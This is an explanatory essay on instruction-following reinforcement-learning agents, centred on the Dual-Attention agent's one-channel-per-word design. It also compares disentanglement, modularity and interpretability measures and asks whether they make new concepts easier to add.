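# Modular, interpretable representations in multitask deep reinforcement learning, and whether they make new concepts easier to add

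## Agents that learn to follow instructions from pixels

An instruction-following agent is a program that receives an instruction such as "go to the red torch", along with images of its surroundings, and moves until it has carried out the instruction. From 2017 onwards, several research groups trained such agents by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network acts in a simulated world and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In most of these networks, the knowledge of a word like "red" is spread over many weights and cannot be located. In *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning*, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues (2019) built a Dual-Attention agent in which every word has its own part of the image representation. They call the agent modular and interpretable, and write that its modularity "allows easy addition of new objects and attributes to a trained model".

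### Policy, reward and episode

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) describes about the simplest agent of this sort. The agent is in a room with two rotating objects and gets a one-word instruction, such as "pencil". At each time step it receives the word and an image of 84 by 84 pixels, then picks one of eight movements. It earns a reward if it bumps into the pencil. The episode ends when the agent bumps into anything or reaches the hundredth time step, and the next episode has other objects and perhaps another word.

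The part of the agent that turns what it observes into a choice of action is its policy, written π(a | s): the probability of taking action a in situation s. For an agent that follows instructions, s consists of the current image and the text. Training adjusts the weights of the network so as to raise the expected discounted return,

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps and γ is a number a little below 1. Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, trained their agent on this objective, and robot researchers still use it in 2026. The discount makes speed pay. With γ at 0.99, the value Chaplot, Lee and colleagues chose, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.67 if it arrives after 40 steps and for about 0.45 if it arrives after 80.

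Reward gives an agent little information, though. An agent that reaches the right object after forty steps receives a single number, and has to work out over many episodes which steps mattered and whether "red" or "torch" made the object right. Hermann and colleagues gave their agent a choice between two objects and a vocabulary of 59 words for shapes, colours, patterns, relative sizes and shades. Trained on reward alone, the agent had learned nothing after millions of episodes. It began to learn when they added other training targets, such as predicting the next image and guessing the instruction from what was in view. "Learning from reward" in this literature therefore often means learning from reward plus other targets, and it is worth checking each time what those targets were and who supplied them.

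The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation, where the network copies an expert's actions. *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding* (Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2017) trained largely the same network both ways. The expert was a program that could read the positions of all objects from the game. When the objects were in plain view, simple imitation reached the right one 97% of the time and reinforcement learning 100%. When the agent had to turn and search first, the rates were 36% and 83%. The paper attributes the gap to exploration, since an agent that learns by trial visits many more situations than an expert does on its direct route.

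### One network for several tasks

In multitask reinforcement learning, a single network learns many tasks at once. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes the dominant way of doing this while the agent interacts with its environment, which is to give the network an identifier or vector for the current task along with the observation. If the agent understands language, the instruction can replace that identifier or vector. Hermann and colleagues trained one agent to pick objects of a given colour, the object next to another object, and an object in the room with a floor of a given colour. The scenes looked alike in all three tasks, so the agent could only tell what to do from the words.

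*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an approach similar to that of the 2017 agents. A single agent works across several simulated domains and robot bodies, and a vector computed from the written instruction identifies the task. Unlike the 2017 agents, which learned to process images from scratch, this one takes its image features from a network that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of pictures and whose weights stay fixed.

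People train one network on several tasks partly to reduce the amount of training needed, because navigating a room and telling a torch from a pillar are useful for any instruction or question. They also hope that knowledge from one task will transfer to another. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to obey "Go to the red torch" and to answer "What color is the pillar?". Ideally, it could then go to the red pillar and say what colour the torch is without further training.

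### Images as channels, sentences as vectors

These agents process images with a convolutional network, which is built from filters, small squares of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath at each position, adds up the products and writes the sum into a grid. The sum is high wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter matches. Each filter produces one grid, called a feature map or channel. The next layer slides its own filters over all of these grids together, so its channels can respond to combinations of patterns. Through successive layers, channels can respond first to edges, then to corners and textures, and eventually to something like a torch.

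The Dual-Attention agent processes a game image of 168 by 300 pixels with three convolutional layers. The first has 32 filters of 8 by 8 that move four pixels at a time, the second has 64 filters of 4 by 4 that move two positions at a time, and the third has 3 by 3 filters that also move two positions at a time. If the network adds no border around the image, each final channel is a grid of 9 by 17 cells. Each cell covers the corresponding part of the image, so a channel can record both whether something is present and where it is.

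This arithmetic doesn't give any channel a meaning. Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues used 64 channels in their last layer, in a layout they adapted from an earlier agent that played deathmatches, and training determined what each channel responded to. The designer chooses the number of channels in the last layer, and the Dual-Attention agent has as many as there are words in its vocabulary.

Text must also be converted into numbers, commonly as a bag of words or a sentence vector. A bag of words is a list with one entry per vocabulary word, set to 1 if the word occurs in the sentence and 0 if it does not. It discards word order, so "go to the red object left of the blue torch" and "go to the blue object left of the red torch" have the same bag. A sentence vector preserves word order. A recurrent network, often a gated recurrent unit (GRU), reads the words one at a time and updates a list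 of numbers after each, and the final list represents the whole sentence. Unlike in a bag of words, no single entry need correspond to a word such as "red". The Dual-Attention agent uses both representations.

The agent must still link the words to the things in view that they describe, which researchers call grounding. To do this, the network has to combine the channels with the text vector, and designs differ mostly in where and how they do so.

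### Two tasks in a Doom room

Work on the Dual-Attention agent repeatedly uses two tasks. In semantic goal navigation, the agent must follow an instruction, such as "Go to the red torch", by walking to the right object. In embodied question answering, it must give a one-word answer to a question, such as "What color is the torch?", and may have to move around until it has seen enough to answer.

Both take place in a room that Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues built in 2017 on ViZDoom, a research interface to the old first-person shooter Doom. Each episode puts five objects in the room, only one of which fits the instruction. The objects come in five types (torch, pillar, keycard, skull key and armour) and four colours (red, green, blue and yellow). An instruction may also call an object tall or short, or ask for the smallest or largest one. Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues used these thirteen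 descriptive words to write 70 instructions, to which Chaplot, Lee and colleagues later added 29 questions. The correct object for an instruction can change between episodes, so "Go to the keycard" may mean a blue keycard in one episode and a yellow one in the next.

In the easy room, the five objects stand in a row in front of the agent. In the hard room, the objects and the agent start at random places, and the agent may see nothing useful until it turns. It has four actions: forward, left, right and answer. The answer action submits the word the network rates most probable. Reaching the correct object or giving the correct answer earns +1, and each time step subtracts 0.001 from the reward. In navigation, the agent also earns a small reward for getting closer to its target, and touching any object ends the episode. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues trained the agent for 10 million frames (single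 images, one per time step) in the easy room and 50 million in the hard one.

An agent that walks to one of the five objects at random succeeds 20% of the time, which is the baseline for every navigation result in this room. A version of the agent that received the text but no image also scored 20%. On the questions that Chaplot, Lee and colleagues held out for testing, this text-only agent scored 33%, presumably because "What color…?" already rules out most of the vocabulary. A score of 35% is therefore a modest success in navigation but barely better than the text-only agent in question answering.

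The room is tiny by present standards, but researchers still train agents on the same two tasks. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays commercial video games with keyboard and mouse. After a long stage of learning from human play, the agent is trained with reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for completing an instruction in the game or correctly answering a question about the game.

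### Four kinds of novelty

Chaplot, Lee and colleagues use "concept" to mean a word together with what it refers to in the image, so the concept "torch" includes both the word and how torches look. A concept can be new to an agent in at least four ways, which differ greatly in how much the agent still has to learn.

The mildest test is recombination, in which an agent that has practised on red torches and green pillars is sent to a red pillar. Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues held back 15 of their 70 instructions, all of which paired an attribute, such as a colour or size, with a type of object in a way that was missing from the other 55. In the hard room, their agent succeeded on 73% of the held-back instructions, against 83% of the ones it had practised.

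Cross-task transfer is more demanding, because the agent learns a word in one task and must understand it in another. In *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018) give the example of "watermelon", which appears during training only as the answer to a question, never in a question or command. The agent must later interpret a sentence that contains it. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues set up the same kind of test in the Doom room. Their training instructions never mention "red" or "pillar" and their training questions never mention "blue" or "torch", but the test sentences do. The agent has seen red pillars and has had to name them, but it has never been told to go to one.

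Some words never appear in training. In the 2020 version of their paper, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues imagine a household robot whose owner buys a lamp. The robot has never encountered the word or learned what lamps look like, and it can't work this out by recombining what it already knows, so the information must come from outside. The source could be labelled pictures, a detector (a separately trained model that marks where lamps are in an image), or a person who names the object. *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (2020) describes an environment for the last case. The agent first explores a room and is told the name of each object. The objects then change places, and the agent must lift the one it is asked for by name. When the names apply for only one episode, the agent can succeed reliably only by remembering what it has just been told.

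Finally, an object may need a new movement. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes to a robot's task by whether they alter the image, the instruction, or the actions an expert would take. A new colour that the instruction names alters the image and the instruction. Swapping a carrot for a zucchini alters all three, because the robot has to grip it differently. In the robot experiments of *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026), a policy adapted to a task kept most of its success when objects changed colour or texture. When an object changed shape but not category, the result depended on the grip. Success fell from 98.7% to 90.7% at putting a bowl in a drawer, and from 99.3% to 2.7% at putting soup and cream cheese in a basket. The policy failed when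 the object was of a different category.

This last kind of novelty cannot occur in the Doom room, because the agent reaches every object by walking into it and would reach a lamp the same way it reaches a torch. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues acknowledge this when they suggest that a trained policy can take on more objects "provided the complexity of navigation remains consistent".

Claims about "new concepts" often mix these kinds. Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues used "zero-shot", which means tested on something new with no further training, for recombination alone, and Yu and colleagues pointed out that Hermann and colleagues' tests also covered only recombination. In the summary of their 2020 paper, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues fault earlier agents for failing to transfer to unseen words and concepts "using only a few examples", which suggests an agent that learns what a pillar is from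 a handful of pictures. In the experiment, however, the agent was given finished detectors for "red" and "pillar", and the number of examples played no part. In robotics, Gao and colleagues similarly complain that each new work proposes and measures its own types of generalization.

### Easier by what measure, and than what

Chaplot, Lee and colleagues also use the lamp example to describe the problems an ordinary agent would have in learning a new object. It would typically need thousands of samples of practice with the object, and it might forget the objects it already knew, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Even with labelled pictures to teach it to recognise lamps, it would need more training to combine the new word with old ones and find the *blue* lamp.

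"Easier" could mean that adding a concept requires fewer labels, requires fewer frames of experience, or preserves more of the agent's existing competence. It could also refer to how well the agent handles the new concept, since an addition that takes little effort may not be worthwhile if it works only half the time. An agent can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, an agent that takes in a new word without practice may still depend on a detector that somebody trained on many labelled images, in which case the work has shifted to building the detector and the total is not necessarily smaller.

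The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. Retraining on old and new instructions together guards against forgetting but takes the full 10 or 50 million frames again. Fine-tuning the existing network on only the new instructions should take far fewer. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues warn that fine-tuning leads to catastrophic forgetting, but they do not report how much their own agent would forget.

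Ordinary networks also learn new words faster once they know some. Hermann and colleagues taught the same twenty shape words to three agents: one that already knew twenty other shapes, one that knew only "ball" and "tv", and one that knew nothing. The more words an agent already knew, the faster it learned. None of the agents had a separate channel for each word. Some of the ease with which a trained agent picks up a new concept therefore comes from prior training alone, and a modular design has to improve on that to show that modularity helps.

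The most demanding comparison today is with large pretrained models, which learn from huge collections of text and images before they act. SIMA 1, DeepMind's earlier game-playing agent, learned language from scratch and was limited to the vocabulary of its annotated gameplay. SIMA 2 is built on the company's Gemini model and, when told to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", can work out that this means the red one. Hardly any everyday word is absent from all of such an agent's training, so adding "lamp" may require no further training. New movements still take training. Kowshik and colleagues gave a pretrained robot policy one demonstration of putting a knife and a donut on a plate, after which it succeeded 27% of the time. Another five to six hours of practice on its own raised that to 80%. This is far less additional training than 50 million frames, and the policy has no separate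 channel for each word.

The question is whether new concepts are easier to add when each word has its own channel than with retraining, fine-tuning or a large pretrained model, and if so, for which kinds of concepts.

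## Disentangled, modular and interpretable are three different properties

The case for one channel per word draws on three properties that people often confuse. A representation is disentangled if it holds different factors, such as colour and shape, in different parts. A network is modular if someone can replace or extend one part without retraining the others. A representation is interpretable if a person can read its parts and use them to predict what the agent will do. How easily an agent can take on a new word depends on modularity. Disentanglement and interpretability affect this only if they also make the network modular, which they don't necessarily do.

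### Scoring a code with two units

Measuring disentanglement normally requires images whose factors the researcher already knows. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, rendered pictures of a teapot in different colours and from different angles. Several models compressed each picture into a code, a list of ten numbers called "units". For each factor, Eastwood and Williams trained a simple predictor to estimate that factor from the code and measured how much the predictor relied on each unit. With a linear predictor, the importance Rᵢⱼ of unit i for factor j is the absolute value of the weight on that unit.

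They derive three scores. Disentanglement is high when each unit matters for only one factor. To compute it, divide the importances of a unit by their total, so that they sum to one, and measure how evenly they are spread:

Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

Here K is the number of factors. Dᵢ is 1 if unit i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each unit's share of total importance, so units that predict nothing hardly count.

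Completeness is high when each factor depends on only one unit. The formula is the same, but with units and factors swapped. Each factor's importances are divided by their total over the L units, and the logarithms are to base L. Informativeness is the predictors' error, so 0 is best.

Take objects that vary in colour, from blue to red, and in shape, from slim to squat, and scale both factors to have mean 0 and variance 1. In the simplest code, one unit holds the colour and the other the shape. Now rotate that code by 45 degrees:

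u₁ = (colour + shape) / √2

u₂ = (shape − colour) / √2

A slim red object, with colour 1 and shape −1, has the code (0, −1.41). Paint it blue and the code becomes (−1.41, 0). Both units have changed, although only the colour did. The rotation has lost no information, however, because a linear predictor can undo it:

colour = (u₁ − u₂) / √2

shape = (u₁ + u₂) / √2

All four weights have the same absolute size, about 0.71, so every Pᵢⱼ is ½ and Dᵢ = 1 + ½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½ = 0. Completeness is 0 for the same reason. Even a small rotation lowers both scores a lot:

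| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per factor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated by 10 degrees | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A representation can also be disentangled without being complete. If two units share the colour equally and a third holds the shape, each unit serves only one factor, so disentanglement is 1, but completeness for colour is only 0.37. An agent with one channel per word also splits colour across units, since "red", "green", "blue" and "yellow" each have their own channel. Each channel is also a map of where something is, so when a red torch moves, the "red" and "torch" channels both change. Even ideal word channels therefore separate colour from type but do not separate either from position.

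The scores depend on the predictor as well as the code. On the teapots, InfoGAN's code scored 0.75 for disentanglement with linear predictors and 0.91 with random forests, which can pick up more complicated relationships. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) turned this dependence into another score, explicitness, which is high when a very simple predictor can recover the factors. An evenly mixed linear code, such as the one rotated by 45 degrees, has the worst possible disentanglement and the best possible explicitness. They also tested 30 learned representations of robot-arm images on new prediction tasks. With linear predictors, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with performance, while disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly. So if a predictor can take weighted sums, it may matter little whether colour has its own unit.

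### A definition based on changes

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement in terms of the ways the world can change. Its example is a grid that wraps around at the edges and contains one object, which can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. Each kind of change leaves the other properties alone. A representation of this world is disentangled if it splits into subspaces such that each kind of change affects only its own subspace.

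Under this definition, a subspace may have several dimensions, and its axes may point in any direction. Colour can take up three units for red, green and blue, or one unit for hue. The code rotated by 45 degrees counts as disentangled because a change of colour moves it along one diagonal and a change of shape moves it along the other. Eastwood and Williams give the same code a score of 0. The two definitions differ on whether factors have to line up with single units, the alignment that a design with one channel per word is meant to achieve.

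The definition of Higgins and colleagues also excludes some separations that sound reasonable, such as having a separate part for an object's rotation about each of three axes. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from doing it in the opposite order, so the rotations are not independent and must share a subspace. A representation is also disentangled only relative to a chosen list of changes. One that keeps colour apart from position, but mixes horizontal with vertical position, is disentangled if position is a single item on the list and entangled if horizontal and vertical position are separate items. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural list and leave finding it to later work.

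### Why images alone cannot settle it

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee finding the right factors from pictures alone without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. The rotated code makes this result plausible. Suppose that colour and shape are independent and that each follows a bell curve of the same width. Plotted against each other, the objects form a round cloud of points. The cloud looks the same after a 45-degree turn, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow bell curves.

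The pictures could have been generated by either of two processes. One picks a colour and a shape and draws the object. The other picks u₁ and u₂, converts them into a colour and a shape, and draws the object. Both processes produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no number of pictures can show which one was used. Yet a code that is disentangled under one process is fully entangled under the other. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, including ones whose cloud is not round. For any such set, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution unchanged and make each new factor depend on all the old ones.

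Some methods may still work on data used in practice, despite the theorem, because their assumptions happen to fit. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image datasets. The random starting point and the strength of the method's penalty mattered more than the choice of method. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels.

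Later researchers have accepted the result and looked for suitable assumptions. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) use rules for recombining parts of two images. A face has exactly one nose, so a mixture must take the nose from one picture or the other, whereas a scene can contain any selection of objects from both. In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) use an agent's own actions. They give the example of a desk lamp with one switch for power and one for colour. Comparing what happens after pressing a switch with what happens after doing nothing isolates the property that the switch controls. Their method recovered the controllable factors from pixels in three small test worlds. It would help less in the Doom room, where the agent can change its own position but not the colour of a torch.

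The theorem does not strictly cover agents that follow instructions, because they receive words and rewards as well as images. It still narrows down where a channel's meaning can come from. If one channel represents "red" and another "torch", the cause must be the words, the rewards, extra labels or the network's architecture, since channels that mix the two concepts would fit the images equally well.

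### Parts wired apart and parts that do separate jobs

Some researchers on disentanglement call a unit "modular" if it depends on at most one factor, which is roughly what Eastwood and Williams call disentanglement. In the study of networks more generally, a network is structurally modular if it has many connections within its parts and few between them, and functionally modular if the parts do separate jobs. Designers control the structure and hope that it will lead the parts to do separate jobs.

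Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with two small networks of 100 neurons each. Each network saw its own handwritten digit. Together they had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. To solve the task, each network only needs to recognise its own digit and tell the other whether it is odd or even, which is a single bit of information. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of possible connections between the networks and calculated a standard measure of structural modularity,

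Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which is 0 when everything connects to everything and approaches 0.5 when the networks are separate. On two of their three measures of specialisation, the networks began to specialise only when Q exceeded 0.49. At that level, fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remain. At a Q of 0.35, which looks strongly modular and corresponds to about 18% of the connections, there was little or no specialisation on any measure.

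In a follow-up, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) studied when specialisation does appear. It was stronger when the networks were small and when each had its own input. It disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because either digit could then be predicted from the other. When both networks received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on the networks being too small to recognise two digits at once. This is a toy experiment, but it suggests a possible problem for agents with one channel per word. The final channels of a convolutional network all take input from the same earlier channels, like the networks that shared their input, so little in the wiring stops a channel labelled "red" from responding to torches.

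With more modules, training can also fail to give each one a distinct role. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) generated data from known rules, such as different ways of adding two numbers, and told the network which rule applied to each example. The network had as many modules as there were rules, and training decided how much each module contributed to each answer. Ordinary training often failed to make each module specialise in one rule. In one example, a module was never active and another covered two rules. Networks trained this way did only slightly better than a single undivided network. Assigning one module to each rule by hand improved performance further, especially when there were many rules, so specialisation was useful.

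A network can also contain several copies of the same function. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched trained networks for the individual weights responsible for a given function and found that common networks fail to reuse their parts. If an agent had learned "red" once for commands and again for questions, anyone editing its vocabulary would have to replace both copies.

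Even a specialised part is replaceable only if the rest of the network can use its replacement. Suppose the "red" channel of a trained agent marks red objects with values around 3, and the policy has adapted to this. If a more accurate detector with values between 0 and 1 replaced it, the policy might treat the detector's strongest signal as noise. To add a word without retraining, a designer needs parts with separate jobs and a fixed format for their outputs.

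### Reading a part and changing it

Interpretability has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a channel is readable: a person can compare it with the image and see that it is bright where the torches are. In the strong form, changing the channel changes behaviour in the way the reading predicts. For example, the agent should stop heading for the torch if we erase the bright patch, and turn left if we move the patch to the left. The definition of "interpretable" at the start of this section requires both forms, but a picture of a channel that is bright in the right places is evidence only of the weak form.

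Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, show that units can look specialised for a task without being functionally separate. They trained recurrent networks on eleven tasks from cognitive science and concentrated on two unrelated ones: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They assigned units to tasks according to which task each unit's activity varied with, then switched off each task's units to check whether only that task suffered. In networks with tanh units, a common type, 30% of the units looked specialised for one of the two tasks. The score for selective damage was 0.00, because removing units that seemed to belong to one task did so much harm to the other. In networks with softplus units, 74% looked specialised and the score was 0.59. Apparent specialisation was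 therefore a fair guide to function in the softplus networks but useless in the tanh networks, and only switching units off revealed this difference.

Training a predictor to read information out of a network has a similar weakness. Béna and Goodman initially wanted to test whether each of their networks had identified its digit by retraining the layer that read out its answer. But this worked very well even when the network's internal connections were random and untrained, because its activity preserved enough of the original image for the new layer to recognise the digit. The test measured what the network itself had computed only after they restricted the output to five neurons. Decoding "red" from an agent's activity therefore shows that the information is there, but not whether the agent uses it.

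### Cases that separate the properties

An agent could have a perfect channel for every word, plus a second, unlabelled route from the image to the policy. If training makes the policy rely entirely on the second route, the word channels are still as disentangled as before, because Eastwood and Williams's scores compare the code with the factors and don't involve actions. Anyone can still read the channels, too. But changing them has no effect on what the agent does, and adding a channel for "lamp" would have none either.

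A network can also be hard to extend even if it is disentangled and its policy depends on its channels. Suppose a representation has one unit for colour and one for shape, and a policy is trained on those two values. If a designer adds a third unit for size, the policy has no weights for it until someone adds and trains them. Higgins and colleagues suggest that separate subspaces could make it feasible to extend a representation as an agent meets new aspects of the world. This is reasonable for the representation, but the policy also needs a way to use the new parts.

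The hand-assigned network of Mittal and colleagues is modular, but its modules are not interpretable. Exactly one module produces each answer, and the rule determines which. One could add a rule by training a new module and leaving the others unchanged. But each module is an ordinary neural network, and knowing which rule it handles doesn't explain how it works or what its units represent. The units may mix the two input numbers in whatever way training produced.

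Readable parts can also be entangled. The Doom room has four colours and five types of object, so a designer could give an agent twenty channels, one for each combination, such as "red torch" and "blue pillar". A person could read every channel, and erasing one could have the expected effect. But each channel depends on both colour and type, so the representation scores badly for disentanglement. It would also be tedious to extend, because a fifth colour would need five new channels, one for each type, whereas an agent with a channel per word would need only one.

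The rotated code is the hardest case to classify, and many real networks resemble it. No single unit represents colour, so a person who inspects the units one at a time can't read it, and replacing a unit would damage both colour and shape. A person who knows the angle can rotate the code back and read both. Saha and colleagues did the equivalent for the networks in which switching off units had failed to damage one task selectively. They searched for directions in the network's activity, each a weighted combination of many units, that were sufficient for one task. Removing these directions instead of single units raised the score for selective damage from 0.00 to 0.37, and allowing directions that were not at right angles raised it to 0.47. The tasks were therefore partly separable, but along directions that did not coincide with the units.

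An agent without a channel for "red" may thus still have a direction for it, which a researcher can read and remove, but finding that direction takes extra work. Saha and colleagues used the correct answers for both tasks to find their directions. Sparse autoencoders search for meaningful directions without such answers, but someone must then work out what each one stands for. In a design with one channel per word, researchers know in advance where to find "red", provided that training actually puts it there.

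## An agent with one image channel per word

The Dual-Attention agent is named for its two kinds of attention, which multiply parts of the image representation by weights so that some parts count more than others. One kind weights channels, and the other weights positions in the image. The agent uses these weights to compute a map of where the relevant objects are, which guides its movements, and a one-word answer.

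### From pixels and words to a map and an answer

Let V be the number of words in the vocabulary, which is also the number of channels, and let xᵢ(p) be the value of channel i at grid cell p. The bag of words has V entries bᵢ, each 0 or 1. A layer after the GRU converts the GRU's output into the sentence vector, which also has V entries, written sᵢ. Each word has the same index everywhere, so if "torch" is word 5, it corresponds to channel 5, b₅ and s₅.

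Chaplot, Lee and colleagues combine these in five steps. Take the question "What color is the torch?":

1. The agent multiplies each channel by its entry in the bag of words, giving bᵢ xᵢ(p). This leaves the "torch" channel unchanged and sets the "red" channel to zero, because "red" does not occur in the question.

2. It adds up the remaining channels cell by cell. A softmax, which exponentiates the sums and divides each by their total, turns them into an attention map m whose values are positive and add up to one:

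   m(p) = exp(Σᵢ bᵢ xᵢ(p)) / Σ_q exp(Σᵢ bᵢ xᵢ(q))

3. It multiplies all the original channels by this map, giving m(p) xᵢ(p). The "red" channel is now back, but it counts most where the torch is.

4. It multiplies each channel by its entry in the sentence vector, giving sᵢ m(p) xᵢ(p). This is necessary because both "red" and "torch" are active at the torch's position, and the question asks only for the colour. The word "color" does not settle this, since it also occurs in "Which object is blue in color?", where the answer is a type of object. The GRU reads the whole sentence and can learn to favour the colour channels for one question and the type channels for the other.

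5. It adds up each channel over all cells and applies another softmax, this time over words:

   aᵢ = exp(sᵢ Σₚ m(p) xᵢ(p)) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ Σₚ m(p) xⱼ(p))

Here aᵢ is the probability that the agent assigns to word i as the answer. The sum over p is the average of channel i, weighted by the map.

To answer "red", the agent thus needs the same channel that "Go to the red torch" switches on. Csordás and colleagues found that ordinary networks often learn the same function twice, but this agent has only one output channel for "red" in both tasks. According to Chaplot, Lee and colleagues, this forces the image network to encode all the information it needs about a word in that word's channel.

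Words like "go", "to" and "the" complicate this. The vocabulary consists of the words in the training instructions and questions, so taken literally it includes them, and every instruction switches on their channels. A channel with the same value c in every cell doesn't change the map, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, exp(c). But if the channel for "the" varies from cell to cell, it changes the map for every instruction. The equations allow training to use such a channel for something unrelated to the word, such as marking walls.

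The bag of words also discards relations. For "Which object is to the left of the torch?", the map would highlight the torch itself. In the 2020 version, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues added a small convolutional network for each of the relations "left of", "right of" and "not". The "left of" network transforms the "torch" channel into another grid of the same size, which can highlight the area to the left of the torch. The remaining steps stay the same. The designers specify which word the relation applies to, so the agent does not have to work this out.

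### One pass for "Go to the red pillar"

Suppose the agent receives the instruction "Go to the red pillar" and sees five objects: a red pillar, a green pillar, a red torch, a blue keycard and yellow armour. For simplicity, we assume that each object fills one cell and that each channel is 1 where its word applies and 0 elsewhere, and we ignore "go", "to" and "the". The grid has 153 cells (9 by 17).

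| Cell | "red" | "pillar" | Sum | exp(sum) | Weight among the five cells | Weight in the full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red pillar | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Green pillar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.18 | 0.017 |
| Red torch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.18 | 0.017 |
| Blue keycard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.006 |
| Yellow armour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.006 |
| Each of the 148 empty cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0.006 |

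Among the five objects alone, the red pillar gets half of the weight. In the full grid it gets less than 5%, while the 150 cells that match neither word together get 92%. The red pillar has 2.7 times the weight of the green pillar in both cases, and 7.4 times that of an empty cell in the full grid.

This flat map is good enough for steering. The policy could subtract the total weight in the left half of the image from the total in the right half, which cancels the background. If the red pillar is on the right and the green pillar and the red torch are on the left, the right half's total is larger by about 0.018. The network can learn to amplify this small difference.

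The flat map is more of a problem for questions, because the answer depends on averages over the whole image. Suppose the question is "What color is the torch?" and the agent sees a red torch that fills one cell and a green pillar that fills three. The torch's cell counts 2.72 times as much as any other, so the averages for red and green are in the ratio 2.72 to 3. If the sentence vector treats all colours alike, the agent will assign "green" a higher probability than "red". It could correct this by approaching the torch, which would then fill more cells, or by turning until the pillar is out of view.

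Higher channel values would make the map sharper. With values of about 2.6 instead of 1, the red pillar would get half of the weight in the full grid, and the torch's cell would count 13 times as much as an unrelated one. The channels can reach such values only if the function that the network applies to its last layer allows them, and *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning* gives two different functions. The main text describes a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so there is no upper limit. The appendix gives a sigmoid, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. If the appendix is right, the map could not be much sharper than in the table as long as only "red" and "pillar" distinguish the cells.

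### What the policy receives

The policy is a separate module. Its inputs are the map as a list of 153 numbers, the current time step, and a task flag that marks the sentence as an instruction or a question. These inputs pass through a layer of 128 units and then a GRU of the same size, which lets the agent remember earlier maps, for example after it has turned away from an object. The final layers output the probability of each action and an estimate of the agent's future return.

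The policy does not receive the V channels, the bag of words or the sentence vector, so the words can affect its movements only by changing the map. Suppose the instruction is instead "Go to the blue torch", with a blue torch in place of the red pillar, a green torch in place of the green pillar and a blue keycard in place of the red torch. The other two objects match neither word. The sums are again 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the same cells, so the map is the same. The policy therefore chooses each action with the same probability, given the same time step and memory.

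This is the basis for the claim that new words are easy to add. If a new "lamp" channel marks lamps just as the "torch" channel marks torches, a policy that can walk to a torch can also walk to a lamp without training on lamps. The designer would add a channel from a separate detector, with the same range of values as the old channels.

However, a drawback of this indifference to words is that the policy cannot tell the blue keycard from an empty cell, because both have exactly the same weight in the table. Touching any object ends a navigation episode, but the agent cannot steer around a keycard that the map does not show. Nor can it steer around walls, unless a channel that happens to be switched on also marks them.

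It is also uncertain whether the map is the policy's only source of information about the scene. In *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning*, the paragraph on the policy module lists only the map, the time step and the task flag as inputs, but the architecture overview and the appendix add the answer probabilities aᵢ. An example episode in the paper is consistent with the policy also receiving these probabilities. Asked "Which is the smallest blue object?", the agent kept turning while its best answer had a low probability, then answered "skullkey" once a blue skull key had come into view.

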